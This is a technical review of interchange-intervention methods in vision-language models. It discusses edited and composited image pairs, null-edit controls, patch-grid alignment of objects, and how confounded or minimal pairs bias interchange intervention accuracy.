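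One published example shows how this could happen. The answer to "Is the shirt blue?" is "no" because the shirt is black, and the rewritten question, "Is the shirt black?", already describes the original photograph. An editor that followed it literally would repaint a black shirt black, and the pair would pass the filter only if the repainting changed the model's answer. About half of the study's questions have the answer "no".

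Wang and colleagues compared CLIP's features for the original and edited images to show that their edits change the image less than other methods do. The table gives the average cosine similarity for three kinds of question.

| Method | Colour | Indoor items | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-SEAM edit | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian noise, weakest | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.488 |
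| Covering part of the image | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
| Redrawing the whole image | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

Masked edits do much better than complete redrawings, which supports using a mask. But an edit that changed nothing would score 1, so the comparison doesn't show whether the target changed.

V-SEAM's results on single attention heads do not depend on the image edits. Wang and colleagues found the important heads by masking one at a time on the original photographs and recording how the probability of the right answer changed. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% and InstructBLIP's from 87.0% to 91.7%, which is evidence that these heads affect the models' answers.

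### Yellow and blue bananas

An experimenter can change an object's colour without a generative editor. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses images from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), a dataset by some of the researchers behind NOTICE. They collected web photographs of 575 objects with a typical colour, such as bananas and strawberries, on white backgrounds. They outlined each object with SAM 2 and gave it an unusual colour by changing the hue of its pixels while keeping their saturation and brightness.

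Direct recoloring changes a yellow pixel with RGB values of (230, 200, 40) to a blue one with (40, 40, 230). This preserves shading and texture, and it avoids using a generative editor, whose learned associations could alter the rest of the picture. Because the background is white, an imprecise mask also does little damage.

Even so, the edit changes luminance as well as hue. "Brightness" here means the largest of the three RGB values, but the eye is much more sensitive to green than to blue. The luminance of the example pixel falls to about 13% of its original value, so the blue banana is much darker than the yellow one. A site that encodes lightness could therefore contribute to the result. Darkening the yellow banana without changing its hue would be a simple control.

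*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* ran nine vision-language models on 100 such pairs each, with the blue banana as the base image and the yellow one as the source. At a middle layer of the network, it replaced the states of all tokens, only the image tokens, or only the text tokens. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour.

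| Model | All tokens | Image tokens | Text tokens | Share of the effect that image tokens retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
| LLaVA-Next | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |
| InternVL2 | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100% |
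| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100% |

The study treats the first column as proof that the chosen layer has a causal role in the answer. This is too generous, because the later layers of a transformer compute the answer from the states they receive. If the question and the number of tokens are the same in both runs, replacing every state at layer $\ell$ gives

$$N_{h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}(s)}(b) = N(s)$$

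so the model simply gives its answer for the yellow banana. Any other layer would have produced the same result. Where the answer did not change, the model had already said "yellow" for the blue banana, or did not say "yellow" for the yellow one. Among pairs where the model had first named the colour in the picture, 79 to 94% of the answers changed. That is close to the 82 to 87% of original images on which Golovanevsky and colleagues found that three models named the colour correctly.

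The same reasoning explains why none of the 900 swaps changed an answer from the usual colour to the colour in the picture. The study presents this as evidence that the effect works in only one direction, but the source image always had the usual colour. Reversing the base and source images would test the claim.

The columns for image and text tokens are more informative because part of the base run remains. In most of the models, replacing the image tokens was enough to change the answer and replacing the text tokens had almost no effect, so at this depth the later layers still take the colour from the image tokens. Qwen2-VL is an exception: replacing its text tokens alone had no effect, but at least 25 of its answers changed only when the study replaced both kinds of token. Some of the colour information had apparently reached the text tokens, but not enough to outweigh a blue banana in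 the image tokens.

Replacing only the last token changed 0 to 1% of the answers. The study concludes that this method, which is standard for language models, fails in vision-language models. The result may instead depend on the layer, since information about the answer may not yet have reached the last token halfway through the network.

### One image and two questions

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the same image of a blue strawberry in both runs, rather than comparing an edited image with an unedited one. Only the question changes, from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?", and the correct answer changes from "blue" to "red". A stray mark from the recolouring therefore cannot distinguish the runs.

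The study covers five models from three families, with 3 to 10 billion parameters. The models named the usual colour for 92 to 96% of the original images but for only 18 to 56% of the recoloured ones, often giving the colour shown instead. Lietzow and colleagues used only images for which a model gave both right answers, which leaves at most about 83 of 469 images for the smallest Qwen model.

They replaced states at the last token in both directions. The decision between the two colours formed over a span of 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network. Replacing the last token's state in this later part did change many answers, which supports the suspicion that the near-zero result for the bananas depends on the layer.

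Between 2.5 and 4.8% of single attention heads had a clear effect. Lietzow and colleagues then disabled the heads that promoted the answer from whichever run supplied the state. Without these heads, 68 to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, whereas only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. They conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and need a small group of heads to answer from memory.

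This is a different question from where a model represents blue. Every part that reads the colour may work identically in both runs, and then a swap between them cannot detect it. The heads might also respond to the word "usually" rather than to a conflict between image and memory, as Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge. To separate the two, they suggest crossing both questions with both versions of the image. For some measure $m$ of what a head does, such as its attention to the image, one would compute

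$$I = \big[m(\text{blue}, \text{usually}) - m(\text{blue}, \text{this})\big] - \big[m(\text{red}, \text{usually}) - m(\text{red}, \text{this})\big]$$

If a head responds only to the wording, it changes by the same amount for both strawberries, so $I$ is zero. $I$ is nonzero for a head that matters specifically when image and memory disagree. This design uses the edited pair again, so the edit needs to be checked.

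Lietzow and colleagues ran one analysis that changed the image and kept the question the same. The heads it identified overlapped strongly with those from the main analysis, but disabling them changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The upper end is far above the 7.5% in the main analysis. The claim that the models see by default still holds, since even 40.6% is below 68%, but the difference is smaller than the main analysis suggests.

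Using one image twice is also practical because it requires no matching second image. Lietzow and colleagues could therefore repeat the experiment on WHOOPS!, a collection of deliberately strange images such as a snowman in the desert, without finding or making a normal version of each scene. They recovered most of the same heads, including all 12 in the largest PaliGemma model, even though they used only 17 to 33 images per model.

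### Checking the target and the rest of the picture

An edit has to change the correct answer, which is easiest to plan before editing. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses a language model to pick, for each multiple-choice question, a wrong option that a single local edit could make clearly true while making the original answer clearly false. That option becomes the counterfactual label. The pipeline produced 4,396 edited images from 5,079 attempts for about 643 yuan, which is cheap enough to discard doubtful edits.

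People can confirm that an edit changed its target. Wen and colleagues had two annotators look at every edited scene, and reviewed the scene again if either annotator said the object was still there. But the annotators judged only whether the object was gone, so their approval does not show that the rest of the picture stayed the same.

Checking that an edit left the rest of the picture unchanged takes a separate measurement. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) scores the region to edit and the rest of the picture separately. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an edit by FLUX.2 or Gemini only if enough changed inside an automatically drawn mask and little changed outside it. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses the average pixel difference between the original and edited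 images outside the mask.

The average pixel difference between two images can be misleading, though. Suppose an editor adds a 32 by 32 pixel bird to the sky of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, and each of the bird's pixels differs from the sky by 100 brightness levels. The average difference is about 0.1 levels. Making every pixel one level brighter instead, which nobody would notice, gives an average of 1. For an interchange intervention, the experimenter should compute the average difference for each patch and look at the largest values, which would reveal the bird.

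Pixel differences also count changes that ought to happen, such as a new reflection, as errors, and they reveal little about what kind of change occurred. *VibeEdit* (2026) uses a judge model with a rubric to check whether the colour palette, camera viewpoint or background layout changed, and whether the editor added, removed or recoloured anything else. The results help to decide which pairs to discard, since a changed viewpoint, unlike a slightly warmer palette, moves objects to other patches.

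### Null edits

Even if these checks find nothing, the network may respond to traces of editing that people and judge models overlook. A null edit, the equivalent of EditCLEVR's no-edit pairs, tests for this. The experimenter gives the same editor the photograph and a request that should change nothing, such as repainting a red car in the same red. The experimenter then repeats the interchange intervention with the resulting image in place of the real edit.

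If the swap changes 70% of the answers with real edits and 5% with null edits, the traces of editing explain little of the effect. If null edits change 40%, much of the apparent effect of colour may come from the repainting. The null edit has to use the same mask and strength as the real edit, because repainting a smaller area leaves fewer traces. Encoding and decoding the picture without repainting it is a weaker test, since it measures the loss from compression but not the effect of newly generated pixels.

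The experimenter can use the same idea to make a better pair by having the editor paint the car once in red and once in blue. These two pictures then serve as base and source, replacing the original red car and a repainted blue one. Both contain generated pixels in the same place, so changing the concept no longer automatically changes the traces. The traces can still differ by chance, and an editor may be worse at unusual colours than at common ones. A null edit of each picture would show whether these differences matter.

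### Repeating the analysis with another editor

Editors alter photographs in different ways, so a result that depends on these differences should change with a different editor. Wen and colleagues tested this in their study of which objects matter most in a scene. They removed objects from 307 photographs to make 1,306 edited scenes, and collected one-sentence descriptions from 227 people and 19 vision-language models. They measured an object's importance by how much the meaning of the descriptions changed when it was removed. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of the scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57 to 65%. Large objects influenced the models more than they influenced people.

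Wen and colleagues then removed the same objects with MAT, an older inpainting model that does not use diffusion. MAT leaves more visible flaws, but the gap between models and people remained, as did the models' greater sensitivity to size. Wen and colleagues also measured how much Nano Banana 2 had changed the images outside the mask. These changes were only weakly related to the size of the removed object (a correlation of −0.17), and with one exception the models responded to them no differently from people.

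The test with MAT has two weaknesses. Both editors received the same masks, so a mask that missed part of an object would affect both sets of images. Wen and colleagues also appear to have reused the human descriptions of the Nano Banana scenes, in which case flaws in the MAT images could affect only the models. Still, a result that depended on peculiarities of Nano Banana 2 would probably not have held with MAT, and studies that swap internal states could use the same test. NOTICE made only a partly equivalent comparison, between inpainted images and pairs of different photographs rather than images from a second editor.

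A second editor can also change parts of the image outside the target. One way to keep those changes out of the pair is to paste only the edited region into the original photograph. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), which traces how three vision-language models judge whether a scene is safe, ran its interventions on both full edits and composites of this kind. Both identified the same layers in all three models.

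## Splicing image patches and hidden states

"Patching" can mean two operations. In one, an experimenter pastes a region of one image into another to make the second image of a pair, and the network processes the result like any other image. The other operation is the interchange intervention itself, in which the network processes two complete images and the experimenter copies the hidden states of some tokens from one run into the other.

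In a standard vision transformer, the two operations coincide at the input. The token for patch $i$ starts as

$$t_i = E x_i + p_i$$

where $x_i$ holds the pixels of the patch, $E$ is the learned linear map and $p_i$ is the position embedding. No other patch contributes to $t_i$. Replacing the base image's $t_i$ with the source image's therefore has exactly the same effect as pasting the source's pixels into that patch. This holds only until the first self-attention step mixes the tokens.

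### Pasting a hazard into a safe image

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* builds a benchmark, SSU-Bench, by pasting pixels. Each of its 60 image pairs combines one request with a safe and an unsafe image. For the request "Can I cross the light now?", for example, the traffic light is red only in the unsafe image. The request and both images are harmless on their own, and the model has to judge whether the combination is safe.

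The researchers built each pair as follows:

1. They generated a safe image and had a generative editor add the hazard. The editor also changed some pixels elsewhere.
2. They marked the edited region with a mask and enlarged it by $r$ pixels on every side, where $r$ is 0.4% of the image's longer side but at least 4.
3. They blurred the enlarged mask with a standard deviation of $r/2$ and kept full weight inside the original mask. The result is a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
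4. They mixed the safe image $I^s$ and the editor's unsafe image $I^u$ according to these weights:

$$I^{\text{new}} = \alpha I^u + (1-\alpha) I^s$$

The new unsafe image is identical to the safe one in every pixel outside the soft mask. The masks cover between 0.36% and 17.6% of the image, with a median of 2.65%, equivalent to a square about 204 pixels wide in a 1,536 by 1,024 image. Xu and colleagues found that editors make the most unrequested change when the target is small, so compositing helps most with small targets.

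Both images are the same size, so a model splits them into the same grid of tokens. The study includes a token in the edited region if any part of it overlaps the mask. The region is therefore larger than the mask, especially in a model with few tokens. Gemma-3 uses only 256 tokens per image, and its median region covers 6.1% of them, so typically more than half of the region is unedited.

InternVL3 cuts an image into up to six tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, so the hazard appears in the input twice. The study also swaps the thumbnail tokens that overlap the mask, since swapping only the tile tokens would leave the second copy in place.

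### Which tokens restore the safe verdict

The unsafe image is the base and the safe image is the source. Recovery is calculated like the effect $R$ of Stöhr and colleagues, but from the model's probability of answering "safe". The table gives the mean recovery over the layers before the handoff layer, the first layer where replacing only the last input token gives a mean recovery above 0.5.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
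|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly, of 60 | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Median number of tokens in the edited region | 46.5 | 76 | 15.5 |
| Recovery, edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Recovery, as many random tokens outside it | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Recovery, all image tokens outside it | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Recovery, all image tokens | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Handoff layer | 44 of 64 | 18 of 28 | 26 of 48 |

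The random tokens restore almost nothing, which suggests that the evidence is in the edited region. But all the tokens outside the region together restore a good deal, and in InternVL3 they restore more than the tokens inside it. The pixels outside the region are identical in both images, so the difference must have reached these tokens through the model's processing. With the editor's original picture, stray edits outside the region could also have explained the difference.

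A random 4% of the tokens contains little of the information spread thinly over the whole image. The control therefore shows that a token in the region matters roughly 18 to 48 times as much as a token elsewhere, based on the figures above, but not that the evidence stays in the region. A stricter control would use the tokens directly around the mask, which are probably the most likely to pick up information about the hazard.

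In later layers, the evidence moves into the hidden states of the text that follows the image. This text is the same in both runs, so its states can differ only because it attends to the image. Swapping all of these states gives a peak recovery of 0.59 to 0.94 shortly before the handoff layer. Swapping only the last token's state has almost no effect before that layer, but restores the verdict almost completely from there on (0.91 to 0.96).

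As with other minimal pairs, a swap that succeeds at the last token may have transferred only the answer. The study therefore also uses a yes-or-no question about the edit itself, such as whether the traffic light is red. The answer to this question reaches the last token at nearly the same depth (layers 44, 20 and 26) as the safety verdict, but it shifts the token's state in a different direction.

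These questions also show which cases the correct-answer filter removes. Across the three models, 114 of the 180 model-pair combinations fail the filter. In 82 of these, the model recognised the content of both images but misjudged the safety of at least one. The recovery figures therefore describe cases in which the model connected the hazard with the request, and in most of the excluded cases it failed to do so.

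### What the compositing changed

With the editor's original unsafe images, the layers and the recovery from the edited region (0.50, 0.36 and 0.35) were close to those for the composites, and random tokens again had almost no effect. The editor's stray changes evidently mattered little for this task. A safety verdict usually depends on a conspicuous object or sign, so such changes might matter more for a question about lighting or texture.

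The study also used 600 pairs from MSSBench, an existing benchmark whose safe and unsafe images are not edits of each other. These images differ in size, so their tokens do not correspond. The researchers could therefore swap only the text after the image, which they aligned by counting from the end of the input. The handoff layers were 44, 18 and 25, within one layer of those for the edited pairs. As in NOTICE, the swaps could not show which part of the image mattered.

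### Noise in place of a safe image

Adding noise to the unsafe image requires no second image. For each of the 66 combinations of model and pair that passed the filter, the study added Gaussian noise to all image tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens' values. It repeated this with three noise samples, then restored the original states one site at a time.

The noise changed the verdict to "safe" at least once for 28 of the 66, and in only 62 of the 198 runs. It also changed the models' scores much less than a safe image did. The gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores changed by a median of 2.7, 2.8 and 5.6 in the three models, compared with 8.6, 7.1 and 17.4 between the two images of a pair. One likely reason is that noise obscures the red light without showing a green one.

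Where the noise changed the verdict, the results agreed with those from the image pairs. The handoff layers were 45, 19 and 24, and the edited region again had much more effect than random tokens. Noise was therefore less misleading here than it appears to have been in BLIP, where Golovanevsky and colleagues got a different pattern when they used photograph pairs. But noise didn't change the verdict for more than half of the usable pairs, and the pairs where it did may be those where the model was least certain.

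### Seams, shadows and reflections

Pasting can leave a visible seam. If the editor's picture is 6 brightness levels lighter than the original at the edge of the mask, a hard cut leaves a 6-level step. With $r = 6$, the soft mask spreads this step over about 12 pixels, or half a level per pixel. Blending works less well if the editor has shifted the background slightly, because the blended strip then contains two faint copies of every edge.

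Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied composites of this kind in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They attribute 97% of the change in the frequency content of an edited picture's background to the editor's encoding and decoding, and restoring the original background pixels removes this change entirely. They also found that the seam did not affect programs that detect generated images, whether or not it was softened.

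This is reassuring, though those programs learned a different task than a vision-language model does. A direct test would be to paste in a null edit through the same mask. The composite would have the seam and the newly generated pixels but no hazard, so any change in the verdict would have to come from the pasting.

Shadows and reflections are harder to handle because a correct edit often changes pixels outside the mask. For example, an oxygen tank beside a table should cast a shadow on the floor. If the mask covers only the tank, compositing deletes the shadow even when the editor drew it correctly. The two images then differ only in the tank, as the experimenter wanted, but the unsafe image is physically inconsistent.

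Removing an object leaves its shadow in the new image, and the network may still detect the object from that shadow. *GeoRemover* (2025) reports that other removal methods either leave remnants of the shadow or distort areas outside the mask. Its method removes the object from a reconstruction of the scene's geometry and then re-renders the image, so the shadow disappears with the object.

Leaving the shadows to the editor doesn't fully solve the problem either. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested editors on 900 requests with physical consequences and used a vision-language model to check the results. No editor without extra training passed more than 63% of the checks on light and shadow or more than 70% of those on reflections.

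When a more detailed prompt described the expected physical effects, the editor Bagel passed 66% of the checks, up from 45%. But the similarity of the unedited area to the original fell from 28.4 to 15.2 decibels, which means a squared error about 20 times as large. An experimenter who wants correct shadows from an editor may therefore have to accept more unintended changes.

The simplest way to avoid problems with shadows is to choose edits that don't change them. About a dozen of the SSU-Bench pairs change only what a sign, label or screen shows. For other objects, the mask can include the shadow, which makes the composite look more natural but adds tokens to the edited region.

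### Earlier explanations that swapped image cells

Swapping parts of two images predates these benchmarks. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) used it to explain why a classifier assigns a photograph to one bird species rather than another. Their method looks for the smallest set of regions that changes the classifier's prediction when replaced with regions from a photograph of the other species.

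The explanation appears as marked regions in two photographs, but the swap takes place inside the network. A convolutional network first converts each image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. If $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the grids for the two photographs, the altered grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1-a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

where $a$ marks the cells to replace, $P$ rearranges the second grid so that any cell can go anywhere, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. This is the same mixture as in SSU-Bench, applied to hidden states. Each replacement has 49 × 49 = 2,401 possibilities, and the method adds the best one repeatedly until the answer changes.

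An earlier version by Goyal and colleagues chose swaps only by their effect on the answer, and it sometimes replaced a wing with a head. Vandenhende and colleagues added a second network that favours matching body parts. Unlike an interchange intervention, this kind of search selects a swap because it changes the answer, so the change cannot also be evidence for a hypothesis about that cell.

### When an object fits the patch grid

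To move one object's tokens, the experimenter has to know which tokens contain it. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, express this as the share of object $k$ that falls in patch $i$:

$$\rho_{ki} = \frac{|S_k \cap P_i|}{|S_k|}$$

Here $S_k$ is the area of the object and $P_i$ is the area of the patch. If one share is 1, a single token receives the whole object and can replace one token in the other run, which is why Lepori and colleagues fitted their shapes into one patch or a block of four. If the edge between two patches cuts a disk in half, each share is 1/2, and moving one token transfers half the disk.

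Such splits are normal. A disk with a radius of 7 pixels is slightly narrower than a 16-pixel patch, so when placed uniformly at random, it fits inside one patch only about 2% of the time. The problem gets worse when the object is in a different position in each image. Suppose it covers patches A and B in the source and B and C in the base. Replacing only A and B inserts the new object but leaves a piece of the old one in C, so the swap has to include all three patches.

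A token also carries its position embedding. If the experimenter replaces the token at patch $i$ with the token from patch $j$, the network receives $E x_j + p_j$. A standard vision transformer encodes location only through the position embeddings, regardless of token order, so the object is still represented at $j$ and nothing is represented at $i$. This could invalidate a test of left and right, though it may be harmless in a test of colour. Some newer encoders instead apply position codes within each attention step, so the token's slot does affect its location.

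Aligning objects perfectly with patches can also change what a network learns. Che and colleagues trained a vision transformer to count black disks and varied only the disks' positions relative to the patch grid. A probe on its output first reached 100% accuracy for every count after 1 epoch with disks centred in patches, 9 with random placement and 14 with disks on patch edges. These figures apparently come from one run each, and all three runs ended at 100%. With centred disks, the count equals the number of occupied patches, so the network never has to combine fragments into objects. An experiment on this network might therefore reveal little about a network that does have to combine them.

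### Six swaps in a transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* uses an aligned dataset that avoids this shortcut. Each image contains 1 to 10 black objects, either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three, and the remaining patches are empty. Two objects can therefore occupy two, four or six patches. The dataset has 100 images for each count. The network is a 12-layer vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned until it counted every training and test image correctly.

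The main example pairs an image of a square and a rectangle with an image of the same square, in the same place, without the rectangle. The study moved three kinds of token between the two images in both directions, one layer at a time.

| Tokens moved | Source image | Base image | Change in the count | Layers with this effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the rectangle | Both objects | Square only | 1 to 2 | Early |
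| Empty tokens at the rectangle's place | Square only | Both objects | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Token of the square | Both objects | Square only | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Token of the square | Square only | Both objects | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token | Both objects | Square only | 1 to 2 | Last |
| Class token | Square only | Both objects | 2 to 1 | Last |

In the early layers, moving the rectangle's tokens adds or removes the rectangle, much as pasting its pixels would. More surprisingly, replacing the square's token with its counterpart from the other run changes the count in the middle layers. The square's patch contains the same black pixels in both images, so a high-level model that adds up the objects predicts no change. By those layers, the token must have received information about the rectangle from elsewhere in the image.

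A token's hidden state can contain information from other parts of the image, so a token whose pixels are the same in both images makes a useful control. If copying its hidden state from one image's run into the other's changes the output, the layer is too deep for testing what a single object contributes.

However, the tokens seem to contain a rough signal that there are more objects, rather than simply the total. The study took tokens from an image of a rectangle and three squares and moved them into an image of the rectangle alone. Moving the rectangle's tokens raised the count from 1 to 2, and adding one square's token raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Adding any two never produced the correct count of 4, which a stored total should have given at once.

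In the middle layers, linear probes decoded the count only weakly from the object tokens but with over 90% accuracy from the class token, although moving the class token had no effect until the last layers. In the last layers, probes also exceeded 90% accuracy on the object tokens, but moving those tokens no longer changed the answer.

The study repeated the swaps on 20 pairs in total and describes the pattern as general, without giving success rates. All the results come from one trained network and perfectly aligned shapes. They show that a token can contain information from outside its patch, but they don't show at which depth this happens in other models.

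### Moving dots between charts

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, moved tokens in three general models: LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. Their images are scatter plots with 1 to 16 dots on the same white background and axes. Each dot has whole-number coordinates and its own combination of shape and colour. The questions ask for the number of dots, a dot's position, the distance between two dots, the dot with the largest or smallest value, or the mean.

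The dots do not have to align with the patch grid. For each pair of plots, the researchers chose the smallest set of rows and columns of tokens that covered the dots in both images. They then copied these tokens from the source run to the same positions in the base run, which inserts the new dots and erases the old ones. Including patches without dots does little harm, because they show the same blank background in both plots.

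At the earliest layer, the swap produced the source plot's answer every time, for all tasks and models. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is at first concentrated in the dots' tokens. This is correct but unsurprising, since the plots differ only at the dots. As they note, a swap before the first attention step amounts to replacing the image.

In deeper layers, replacing only the dots' tokens succeeded less often, while the effect of replacing the other tokens stayed about the same or grew. Replacing the whole layer always worked better than replacing either group alone. The swaps were made in the vision encoder, which never receives the question, so these tokens cannot simply contain the final answer. This makes label leakage less of a concern than in an experiment that swaps the last token of a prompt.

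The falling success rate does not reliably measure how much information has left the dots' tokens. After a swap in a deep layer, the dots' tokens contain information about the source plot, while the other tokens still contain information about the base plot. The language part of the model may use either. A swap can therefore fail because the information has moved, or because it is still there but conflicts with the surrounding tokens.

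### How far to extend the swap

The contradiction arises because object information spreads into the background. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read the order of three objects from the objects' own tokens. The probes also worked on background tokens in strips aligned with the objects. Moving only the tokens of coloured squares did not reliably change the model's answer, but moving their background strips with them did.

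The researchers repeated the analysis on spliced photographs. They merged pairs of pictures that shared a central object, such as a chair, into 1,074 scenes with another object on each side of it. The scenes showed real objects, but only in horizontal arrangements.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* uses image pairs in which two objects trade places and compares three sizes of intervention site: the tokens inside the objects' bounding boxes, the rows or columns that run through the objects, and all image tokens. The information is still local if intervening on the boxes works as well as intervening on the larger sites, and it has spread if only the larger sites work.

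Swapping a larger site removes more traces of the base image but also transfers more of the source. In SSU-Bench, swapping only the region's tokens leaves the rest of the image in its unsafe state, a combination that no real image would produce. Swapping all the image tokens avoids this, but the result no longer shows where in the image the hazard was.

For any region made of whole patches, the experimenter can also paste the source's pixels into the base image and run the network on the result. This shows how the network responds when every token has processed the change, and it provides a baseline for swaps at deeper layers. If the answer changes for the pasted image but not after a swap at layer 8, the network uses the region, and the swap missed information that had already spread to other tokens. If the answer changes in neither case, the choice of layer does not explain why the swap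 had no effect.

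## How confounded pairs distort intervention accuracy

Few image pairs differ only in the concept under test, and even those can give a misleading score. Two binary concepts are enough to work out how large the error can be. Let A be 1 if an object is red and 0 if it is blue, and let B be 1 if it is round and 0 if it is square. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a site carries A, and the network answers correctly on every base image.

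### Pairs whose answer should stay the same

A site that the network never uses still has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of $u$, where $u$ is the share of pairs whose counterfactual label equals the base image's label.

The value of $u$ depends on the task. Suppose all four kinds of object are equally common and the experimenter draws base and source at random. If the task is "A xor B" (the answer is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1), the label changes whenever A changes, which happens in half the pairs, so $u$ is 0.5. If the task is "A and B", the label changes only when A changes and the base object is round. That happens in a quarter of the pairs, so $u$ is 0.75. An IIA of 75% is therefore some evidence for the site in the xor task but no evidence in the "and" task.

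*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) corrects for this by reporting

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - u}{1 - u}$$

which turns an IIA of 0.9 in the "and" task into 0.6. The correction is useful, but it treats every failure as a missing effect. A site that changes 60% of the answers that should change, and leaves the others alone, scores 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 = 0.9. A site that changes all of them correctly but spoils 13% of the other answers also scores 0.9, and the corrected figure is 0.6 for both.

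Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring two sets of pairs separately. In the sensitivity set the source changes the variable under test, and in the invariance set it doesn't. They warn that a method that has learned nothing can still score perfectly on a test set full of invariant pairs. Their split works well in tasks like xor, where changing the variable always changes the answer. Splitting the pairs by whether the label changes is safer, because in the "and" task half of the pairs that change A leave the answer the same, so an unused site would score 50% even on the sensitivity set.

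### When the site carries only the answer

Now suppose that the task is "A xor B" and the site carries nothing except the network's final answer. Let the base object have values $a$ and $b$ and the source object $a'$ and $b'$. The counterfactual label is $a' \oplus b$, where $\oplus$ stands for xor, but the swap produces the source's answer, $a' \oplus b'$. The two agree exactly when $b = b'$, so

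$$\mathrm{IIA} = P(b = b')$$

Suppose the base is a blue square, whose answer is 0. If the source is a red square, the counterfactual label and the source's answer are both 1, so the swap succeeds. If the source is a red circle, the counterfactual object is still a red square and the label is still 1, but the source's answer is 0, so the swap fails.

This site has an IIA of 100% on minimal pairs, 50% on random pairs and 0% on pairs where B always differs. A site that carries A would score 100% on all three. Minimal pairs therefore can't be used, on any task, to distinguish a site that carries a concept from one that carries the answer computed from it. Adding more minimal pairs doesn't help, because both sites would still score 100%.

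Letting B differ is not always enough either. In the "and" task, a blue source object makes both the counterfactual label and the source's answer 0, whatever the shapes are. Intervening on a site that carries only the answer therefore produces the counterfactual label in half of the pairs in which B differs. The experimenter should keep only pairs in which the source's answer differs from the counterfactual label. In Lepori and colleagues' relational task, the two matched in about half of the pairs.

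Chang and colleagues use sources of this kind with Gemma-2-2B, a language model that answers multiple-choice questions about colours. They look for two variables, the position of the right option and its letter. If the source only reorders the colours, the two variables change together. For example, when the source's right option is third, the swap gives "C" whether it copies the position or the letter. If the source also has new letters and its third option is "Q", copying the position still gives "C", but copying the letter gives "Q". With a mixture of sources, distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an average IIA of 92% for the position and 87% for the letter. In one run the best layers were 17 for the position and 20 for the letter, which is plausible because the model has to find the right option before it can output its letter.

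### A confound that travels with the concept

In the third case, the task is to report A, but the network has learned a shortcut that uses only B. All red objects in the base images are round and all blue ones are square, so the shortcut always works there. Every source image has the other colour from its base image, and in a share $r$ of the pairs it also has the other shape.

The experimenter tests the site where the network stores B. After the swap, the output is the source's B. This equals the counterfactual label, which is the source's A, exactly when the shape changed along with the colour:

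$$\mathrm{IIA} = r$$

If shape changes in nine pairs out of ten, the IIA for colour is 90%, even though the network never uses colour. A network that uses colour but occasionally fails could also have an IIA of 90%. Minimal pairs would expose the shortcut, because $r$ would be 0 and so would the IIA.

With photographs, the experimenter usually doesn't know $r$, and as Sonthalia and colleagues remark, two images can rarely match in every other concept.

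### Two kinds of minimal pair

The table gives the IIA for A, as a percentage, in each of these cases, with rows labeled by what differs between base and source. The first row applies to either task in a network that uses A, the second and third rows to the xor task, and the last row to the network with the shortcut.

| What the site carries | Only A differs | Only B differs | Both differ | Neither differs | Average |
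|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the final answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Nothing the network uses | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| B, the only concept the network uses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

If the four kinds of pair are equally common, all three wrong sites score 50%, so the average shows that a site is wrong but not how. The first two columns alone distinguish all four sites. An experimenter who can only make minimal pairs, for instance with an image editor, can therefore still detect label leakage by swapping the supposed colour site between images that differ only in shape. If the model's answer changes, the site carries more than colour.

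Chang and colleagues choose their intervention sites using a set of this kind. Their task asks whether two comparisons agree, which is xor with the answers reversed. Half of the 1,000 pairs change only one comparison, and half change only the other. Intervening on a site that carries only the answer gives the right output on one half of the pairs and the wrong output on the other.

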